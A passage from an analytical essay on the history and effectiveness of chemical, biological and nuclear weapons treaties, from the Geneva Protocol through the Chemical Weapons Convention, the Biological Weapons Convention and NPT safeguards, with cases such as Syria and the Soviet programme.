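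The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole about projectiles by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It also bans bacteriological warfare, but it does not ban making or storing any of these weapons. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations, under which they were bound only towards other parties, and no longer bound towards an enemy if it or its allies used gas first. The protocol therefore amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first, made by governments that kept stocks so that they could retaliate.

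The 1925 Geneva Protocol's promise not to use these weapons did little for countries that could not retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties when Italian aircraft began dropping and spraying mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in December 1935. The League of Nations had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it lifted them in 1936, after Italy won. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas many times in China between 1937 and 1945 and spread plague there with infected fleas. It did not use these weapons against American forces, which could have retaliated in kind.

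Iraq had joined the protocol in 1931 and reserved only the right to retaliate. In 1983 it started using mustard gas against Iran, and in 1984 it added tabun, the first nerve agent that any army is known to have used in battle. Nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax, so victims can no longer breathe. A United Nations team confirmed the attacks in March 1984. The Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986 and imposed no penalty. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, and killed thousands of civilians. The protocol did not clearly apply there, because it governs war between states.

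### Why armies did not use gas in Europe in the Second World War

The armies that fought in Europe between 1939 and 1945 had large stocks of gas but made almost no use of it in battle. This restraint is the Geneva Protocol's most famous success, if the protocol was responsible for it. Scholars attribute the restraint to deterrence, the low military value of gas or a taboo against using it.

The case for deterrence is strong. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had the nerve agent tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents, but German experts told Hitler that they probably did. The contrast between Japan's conduct in China and towards the United States also fits deterrence.

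Gas was also inconvenient. Soldiers had masks, the wind could change, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army as much as a retreating one. The German army especially depended on speed and on hundreds of thousands of horses. Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the professional culture of the armed forces mattered more than the treaty, because commanders who had built their plans around other weapons did not want to fight with gas.

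Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), replied that this reluctance also needs explaining. Armies adapted to other awkward weapons but had neglected gas partly because politicians and the public considered it illegitimate, so its low military value was partly a result of the norm. Churchill felt little of the taboo. In July 1944 he asked his military staff to study a gas attack on Germany without considering morality. They advised against it because it would hinder the Allied advance and bring retaliation against British cities.

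The best support for Price's view comes from the Pacific. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, and American planners had proposed gassing the garrison of Iwo Jima before the landing. According to later accounts, President Roosevelt refused. The same government burned Japanese cities and used atomic bombs on two of them, so a general concern for Japanese lives does not explain the refusal. The explanation is less clear in Europe. Germany's leaders murdered enormous numbers of prisoners with gas in their camps, and it is difficult to believe that a taboo kept them from using it on the battlefield. Deterrence and military inconvenience are enough to explain their restraint. If those were the reasons, the protocol lasted in Europe because of a military balance that Ethiopia and China did not have.

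### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators began serious work on a ban on possession in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties. It now has 193. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. In the first article, parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and agree to destroy those they have. Each party must turn these duties into national law. NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* shows that India did so by copying the treaty's wording into a statute. The convention permits no reservations to its articles, so a member cannot keep a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

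The definition of a chemical weapon avoids the mistake of 1899 by covering every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless a party intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal in a waterworks, but it is a chemical weapon if a helicopter crew intends to drop a barrel of it on a town. The definition also covers newly invented poisons because it doesn't depend on a list of substances.

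Inspectors need a list because they cannot examine every chemical plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three schedules, which set out what governments must declare.

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX and other nerve agents; mustard gas | No country may hold more than one tonne, and only for research, medicine or protection; no transfers to non-parties |
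| 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Declaration and inspection above set quantities; no trade with non-parties since 2000 |
| 3: large commercial use | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both used in industry and as weapons in the First World War | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; buyers in non-party states must certify the final use |

The parties can change the schedules without a new ratification, much as the Montreal Protocol's limits can be adjusted. They first did so in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. The general purpose criterion already made Novichoks illegal as weapons, but the change obliged governments to declare them.

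The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks the declarations. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary factories, including plants that make no scheduled chemicals but could be converted. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative, and inspectors compare each site with its declaration rather than search the country for undeclared sites.

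Trade restrictions give governments another reason to belong, through the mechanism Barrett described for the ozone treaty. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing exports of Schedule 2 chemicals. But the scheduled chemicals are a small part of the chemical trade, so countries outside the treaty lose little, and the restrictions have not persuaded the last four to join.

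### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The convention gave possessors ten years from 1997 to destroy them and allowed extensions until April 2012 at the latest. Albania, with only a few tonnes, missed its 2007 deadline by some weeks after its incinerator broke down. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline by years. Incineration was expensive, and people living near the depots fought it in court.

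In December 2011 the other parties decided to let Russia and the United States continue destroying their chemical weapons past the deadline, with extra reporting and visits. Only Iran voted against. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, by which time all declared stockpiles had been destroyed under inspection. As with Russia's late closure of its CFC plants, the parties accepted a missed deadline to keep the commitment, and in both cases the commitment was eventually met.

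The declared stockpiles did not include all chemical weapons. Japan's army left large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945, and the convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the Chinese delegation as saying that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next, in 2027. The larger problem is weapons that a government never declared. In March 2024, less than a year after the last declared munition was destroyed, the OPCW's director-general warned of a heightened risk that chemical weapons would re-emerge (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2024).

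### The inspection that no government has requested

The negotiators had foreseen that governments might hide weapons, so Article IX lets any party request a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of that arrival. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

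No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but did not request one. In April 2018, after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one of those targets and argues that the three governments should have sent inspectors.

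Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. A government with strong evidence may prefer to publish it, while one with weak evidence risks an inspection that finds nothing. The accused government will certainly present that result as proof that it has no weapons, even if inspectors checked only one site. Four and a half days may also be long enough to move munitions, though chemical traces can stay in soil and concrete for years. A request could provoke a counter-request to inspect the accuser's own defence laboratories. And after almost thirty years without a request, the first would look like a much graver accusation than the negotiators intended.

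No one can observe whether the unused right to demand a challenge inspection still deters anyone. A government planning a secret factory has to allow for the chance of an inspection, but it can also see that Syria and Russia, both accused many times, never had to admit a challenge team.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026), though other counts are lower. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia proposed disarmament instead. Syria joined the convention in September. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations shipped out its declared chemicals by mid-2014, during a civil war, and inspectors later confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

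Syria's declaration was false. From 2014 the OPCW recorded 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it, and more than a decade later had resolved only seven. Meanwhile, government forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns and used sarin again in 2017. Since the convention had no procedure for identifying who was responsible for an attack, the Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to do this. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017.

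The parties to the convention then acted through their annual conference, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote and where, unlike in the Security Council, nobody has a veto. In June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to give the OPCW authority to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the team set up to do this found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks at the end of March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

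In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind the 2017 attacks and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first such penalty against any member. The penalty was mild for gassing civilians, and it came four years after the attacks. The Syrian government stayed in the convention and did not change its conduct.

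Inspectors could check Syria's declaration only after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to the Executive Council, states that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. From March 2025, inspectors visited over 20 of them with the new government's help. They interviewed former weapons experts and found buried barrels containing at least two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the army opened an inquiry.

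The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from 67 countries (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the demanded measures first. In late May, the OPCW still counted none of them as complete and listed 19 of the 26 gaps as open. But the conference had relaxed the condition in November 2025, allowing the Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". Relaxing it was probably sensible, since the new government had inherited the violations and was helping to expose them. The episode also shows that imposing and lifting the penalty were never automatic, and depended on what a majority of members thought of the government in Damascus.

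In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, the first such operation there since 2014, and in November they identified what is probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The Syrian minister who attended the parties' conference that month said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

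The inspectors knew within about a year of Syria's accession that its declaration was incomplete. They could not resolve the gaps while the government obstructed their work, and no member requested a challenge inspection. When they eventually gained access, their files gave them questions to ask and a list of places to visit.

### Russia, Ukraine and Sudan

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Six months later, somebody smeared a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks in secret in the 1970s and 1980s, and Russia had declared none of them. Skripal and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess died some months later, after her partner found and gave her the discarded perfume bottle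 that had held the poison. In 2020 a Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the type of poison in both cases but did not identify who had used it. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. Britain also considers it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain South American frogs, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. An assassin needs grams of poison or less, and routine factory inspections are unlikely to find a programme that small.

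The allegations about Ukraine concern far more attacks, but with a much weaker chemical. Ukraine had reported over 10,000 Russian breaches since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* of October 2025, which also cites Dutch and German intelligence findings that Russian use was escalating. Most of the reports concern riot control agents, such as tear gas, which soldiers drop from drones to drive opponents out of trenches and into gunfire. The convention lets police use these agents but forbids them as a method of warfare. The ban matters because tear gas was the first step towards chlorine in 1914 and 1915, and because a soldier under attack can't tell which gas is coming.

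OPCW staff have confirmed a riot control agent in samples that Ukraine collected at the front, which establishes that the agent was used but not who used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation that blamed Russian forces. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero told the other parties that OPCW staff had judged the investigation's methods to meet their own standard. As the next step, it asked for an independent OPCW finding on who was responsible. Russia accuses Ukraine in turn. Its ambassador, quoted in TASS's *Kiev’s allies cover up its chemical weapons crimes against Russia*, claimed to have photographs and video of "illicit military-chemical and biological activities" and said that Russia would publish its own investigations later. The OPCW has not confirmed those claims.

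The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in the civil war, and it imposed sanctions. American newspapers published more detailed allegations in September 2026. But the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members that nobody had given her staff any detailed information, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). UA.News' *Sudan excluded from chemical weapons ban governing body* reports that some governments have formally asked Sudan for explanations under the convention. This is a milder step than asking for an inspection. Sudan says a national committee is looking into the matter.

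### The conference of November 2026

The parties met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026 with all of these cases before them, and they expressed their disapproval mainly through elections. Sudan lost its seat on the Executive Council. Russia had lost its seat in 2023, when it fell one vote short. It tried again in 2026 and received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026). It had received 65 in 2023 and 51 in 2025. A Russian diplomat complained that Western states were interfering with each region's right to choose its own representatives.

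The falling count is the most visible consequence Russia has faced inside the organisation. It remains a member with full voting rights, whereas the parties suspended Syria. One obvious difference is that the OPCW has formally attributed attacks to Syria but none to Russia.

The inspectorate is short of money. About 20 million euros of the 2026 budget, a quarter of the total, was still unpaid at the time of the conference, and Dallafior asked all her divisions to pause operations from 1 December, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports. Late payments can thus weaken a verification system even if no party withdraws from the treaty. The revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 industry inspections, which restores an earlier number. In 2023 a few states also blocked an agreed statement at the five-yearly review. The next review, in 2028, is the main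 occasion for updating the inspection rules.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1969 President Nixon renounced American biological weapons, which his advisers considered unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear arms. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because the chemical negotiations were stuck on inspection. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it now has close to 190 parties.

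The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose. Parties may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective ends. A country may keep anthrax bacteria in a laboratory to test a vaccine, for example, but may not grow tonnes of them.

The Biological Weapons Convention includes no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States, which was giving up its weapons anyway, did not insist on them. Parties promise to consult each other about problems. A party that suspects another may complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. Only Russia is known to have used this procedure, in 2022, over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation by three votes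 to two, with ten abstentions.

Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have had a political commitment to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. In recent years only a little over half have done so, and nobody checks the reports. The convention's permanent office had three staff until the parties added a fourth in 2022, while the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, has several hundred.

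### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, but it began expanding its biological weapons programme shortly after signing. A decree in the early 1970s set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise that ran weapons laboratories and factories. Biopreparat and military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tonnes of dried anthrax in a wartime year.

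In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant and accused the Soviet Union in 1980, but they could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. When Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit the city in 1992, they mapped where the victims had been on one day in April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the plant, in the direction of that day's wind. Sheep and cows had died farther along the same line.

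Foreign governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, beginning in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, a director at Biopreparat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's sites, and some visits took place. The arrangement broke down within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories. Outsiders still do not know what became of all the work done there.

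The breach therefore lasted about twenty years, while the treaty stayed in force and the violator remained in good standing. No party withdrew when the facts came out, and none used the breach as a reason to suspend its own obligations. This may be because few governments wanted biological weapons. It is also consistent with a strong norm. Like Krasner's spies with diplomatic cover, even the Soviet leadership, with thousands of people working on the weapons, would not publicly claim a right to them.

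### Attempts to add verification

Yeltsin's admission and the discovery of Iraq's biological programme after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. Negotiations on a protocol started in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories, and a small organisation would handle the declarations, visit a random selection of the laboratories and carry out investigations on request.

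The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

The first American objection is a serious one, because biological weapons are harder to detect than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of ingredients and leaves lasting traces. Bacteria can be grown from a few cells, and a fermenter used to make a vaccine can make a weapon and be sterile again within a week. Inspectors cannot check stocks of bacteria against records, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Supporters of the protocol answered that its purpose was to make cheating expensive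 and risky, since a large programme needs buildings, staff and supplies that have to fit a cover story. United Nations inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient used for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and inspectors under the protocol would have had far weaker ones.

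The parties did not seriously return to the subject until their review conference in December 2022, which set up a working group to study stronger measures, including verification and compliance. The UN Secretary-General called the result "a glimmer of hope", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to help countries with peaceful biology. Neither would have carried out inspections. The convention works by consensus, however, and the group did not reach it.

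In late 2026, more than fifty years after it was signed, the Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectorate. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described the convention as facing a defining test. In November, Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argued that any new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and equipment, and risks from artificial intelligence.

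### What inspection added

Members of the chemical convention know that about 72,000 tonnes of agent no longer exist, because inspectors watched the destruction. Russia and the United States would have to rebuild production lines to regain their old arsenals, so preparing for a large chemical war would take them longer than it once did. Members of the biological convention had only each other's word, and the Soviet Union's was worthless. Destroying a biological stock also delays rearmament less, since a country that keeps a freezer of cultures can regrow it.

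Declarations also gave investigators specific claims to check. Syria's false declaration of its stockpile led to 26 specific questions, and Syria's answers, or its failure to answer, became grounds for a penalty. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, by contrast, the American government had no agreed procedure for asking about a suspect building, and the Soviet account of the outbreak was not discredited for thirteen years.

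Some of the apparent benefit of inspection comes from the voting rules. Members of the chemical convention could create its attribution team and suspend Syria because each decision needed only two-thirds of those voting. If decisions had required consensus, Russia could have blocked both, and the inspectors would have kept reporting the same 26 gaps. The biological convention lacks both majority voting and inspectors, so a simple comparison of the two conventions cannot separate the effects of inspection from those of the voting rules.

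The number of known violations is not a good guide either. Suppose that governments commit ten serious violations of a treaty without inspectors, and outsiders discover two. With inspectors, governments might commit only five, and outsiders might again discover two. The number of known violations would be the same, although inspection had halved the cheating and doubled the rate of detection. More violations have come to light under the chemical convention in recent decades than under the biological one. This could mean that governments find chemical weapons more tempting, that gas attacks are easier to notice than laboratories, or that inspection works.

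The treaties also differ because the industries they affect differ. Governments agreed to inspect chemical plants partly because inspections were feasible and the chemical industry accepted them after years of consultation and trial inspections. They failed to agree on biological inspections partly because the same was not true of drug companies. Governments adopted inspections where it was easiest to do so, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised. The same article on inspections would therefore not have produced the same results in the biological convention.

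The biological convention shows that a ban on possession can keep all its members for half a century without inspectors, even members that break it. The Soviet Union risked almost nothing by staying, and leaving would have removed its cover. Syria and Russia also stayed in the chemical convention, where violators had more to lose, but still not very much. Membership helped all three governments conceal their violations. The absence of withdrawals is therefore poor evidence that members were content with the rules, and no evidence that they followed them.

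## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. It has been in force since March 1970, despite this unpromising basis for a permanent treaty. The United Nations counts 191 parties, and at most one has left. There are also far fewer nuclear-armed states than experts in the 1960s expected, though it is hard to establish how much of this the treaty caused.

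### The bargain and its extension

Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can qualify. These five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

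The treaty's negotiators included disarmament because few people expected other states to renounce the bomb indefinitely while five kept theirs, according to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at the treaty's review conferences. But the disarmament clause, Article VI, sets no deadline. The two superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, Carl Robichaud notes in the magazine *Asterisk*.

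A non-nuclear state also gets its neighbours' promise not to build nuclear weapons, which may matter more to it than disarmament. Chile, for example, has more reason to care whether Argentina builds a bomb than whether France dismantles one. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have strengthened this promise by joining a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But if one country in a tense region leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its neighbours lose a main reason for staying, so one exit could lead to others.

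In 1968 Italy and West Germany, among others, were unwilling to make a permanent commitment. Article X therefore gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. (Some accounts say that it then needed renewal every five years, but they confuse renewal with the review conferences.)

In 1995, some non-aligned governments wanted to renew the treaty for repeated fixed terms, so that they could refuse renewal if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. The United States and its allies wanted to extend it indefinitely. A clear majority agreed with them, and the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote. The same package contained principles on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Gaillot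 (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, counts the extension among the successes of the review process. It certainly helped the treaty survive formally, but the non-nuclear states gave up the one date on which they could have ended the treaty together, in exchange for promises that nobody could enforce.

### How safeguards work

Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement covers all of the member's nuclear material, which IAEA inspectors check much as auditors check a company's accounts.

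The government begins by reporting how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and by giving the IAEA the design of each plant. The operators then keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors visit, count and weigh containers, take samples and calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 80 left. If inspectors find only 79.5, they have to judge whether the missing half-kilogram is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that nobody can open without leaving a trace.

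The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. To detect a loss in time, inspectors check material that is nearly ready for a weapon about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year. Detection is difficult at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error.

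When inspectors cannot resolve a problem, they report it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by majority vote and refer it to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

Inspectors who check only declared nuclear material can catch a state that diverts it, but not one that runs a separate secret programme. Iraq, a party to the treaty since 1969, ran such a programme. In the 1980s inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium there and at other sites. The IAEA learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the power to search the country.

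*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an expert judgement that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. The roughly 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium it attributes to Iraq's secret programme was fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. Inspectors had been counting this fuel all along, and after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize it between two inspections.

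The Board responded between 1991 and 1993 by confirming that inspectors must verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct, which means looking for undeclared material as well as checking that the declared material is still there. Inspectors also needed new powers, which the Board approved in 1997 as a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit any of these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

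These visits resemble the challenge inspections that no member of the chemical convention has ever requested. But the IAEA's own staff request the visits, so no government has to accuse another, and inspectors use the power routinely.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, like an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, binds only states that accept it. Robichaud counts about 140 that have. Syria had not, and the IAEA largely missed the reactor Syria was building at Al-Kibar until Israel bombed it in 2007.

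### Forecasts from the 1960s

President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years. Robichaud's essay lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, though India and South Africa took longer than ten years and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. McNamara's list was fairly good, but the prediction that many more countries would follow as the cost fell was wrong.

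The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states once forecast and today's nine does not measure the treaty's effect, because the forecasts may have been wrong about what would happen without it. Even so, the failed forecasts are often the first evidence people cite for the treaty. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026), for example, credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Many analysts assumed that countries would build the bomb once they could. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from three cases. Official predictions also changed quickly. In the mid-1960s the CIA expected only one new nuclear power within ten years, but in 1975, a year after India's first test, it listed ten candidates.

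### How much the treaty caused

Sceptics mainly argue that the NPT has the selection problem Downs and colleagues raised, since only governments that do not want the bomb join. The political scientist Richard Betts called the treaty an effect of non-proliferation rather than a cause.

Statistical studies have not settled whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 such studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Governments hide their programmes, and there are so few cases that recoding one or two countries can change a result.

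*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the NPT's effect on whether countries pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu used measurable characteristics of each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched each member with a non-member that looked equally likely to ratify. If the matching works, the two countries should have wanted the bomb about equally, and any remaining difference in their behaviour is due to membership. They estimated the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

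Fuhrmann and Lupu's answer to the selection problem depends on how closely the members and non-members they compare resemble each other. If two governments seem similar but one secretly wants a bomb, the effect of that wish will look like an effect of the treaty. This is plausible, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Their test showed that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Almost every country has been a member since the 1990s, so the comparison also depends mostly on earlier decades, when France, Argentina, Brazil and many others were still outside the treaty. If the treaty also restrained non-members, for example by encouraging stricter export controls, comparing them with members would understate its effect.

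The other explanations for why most states have not acquired nuclear weapons are alliances, supplier controls, cost and American pressure. The United States protected its allies and expected them not to build their own weapons, and the Soviet Union did not let its Warsaw Pact allies pursue them. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of items that they would sell only under safeguards. In the 1970s the United States threatened to reconsider its ties with South Korea and Taiwan, and both stopped their programmes.

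McNamara's eight countries offer a small test of the treaty's effect. The four that abstained (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) had all joined the NPT by 1976. The four that built weapons were outside it when they did so, though China and Israel had theirs before there was a treaty to join. But three of the four that abstained were also American allies, while none of the four builders could rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Alliances can explain every outcome except neutral Sweden's without reference to the treaty. Cost explains less, since Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while poor, and Japan and Germany could easily have paid for them.

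South Korea's history suggests that it may be a mistake to try to separate the treaty's effect from that of allied pressure. American and Canadian pressure led it to ratify the NPT in 1975, while it still had a weapons programme. Membership then gave inspectors access and gave its allies a clear standard to hold it to. Kaplow (2015) found that the non-proliferation agreements a state has joined significantly affect how likely other states are to take on the burden of enforcement if it seeks the bomb. He thinks other states treat membership as a sign of the state's intentions, and so of whether pressure will work.

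Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) see the whole regime as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from their allies and clients. This fits the treaty's origins well, since China's 1964 test alarmed both superpowers. It fits the later history less well, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War.

The treaty probably had a real effect, but mainly by making pressure from other countries better informed and easier to justify. If so, its effect depends on powerful states continuing to care about proliferation, and the text alone would do little to restrain a determined government.

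### States that never joined

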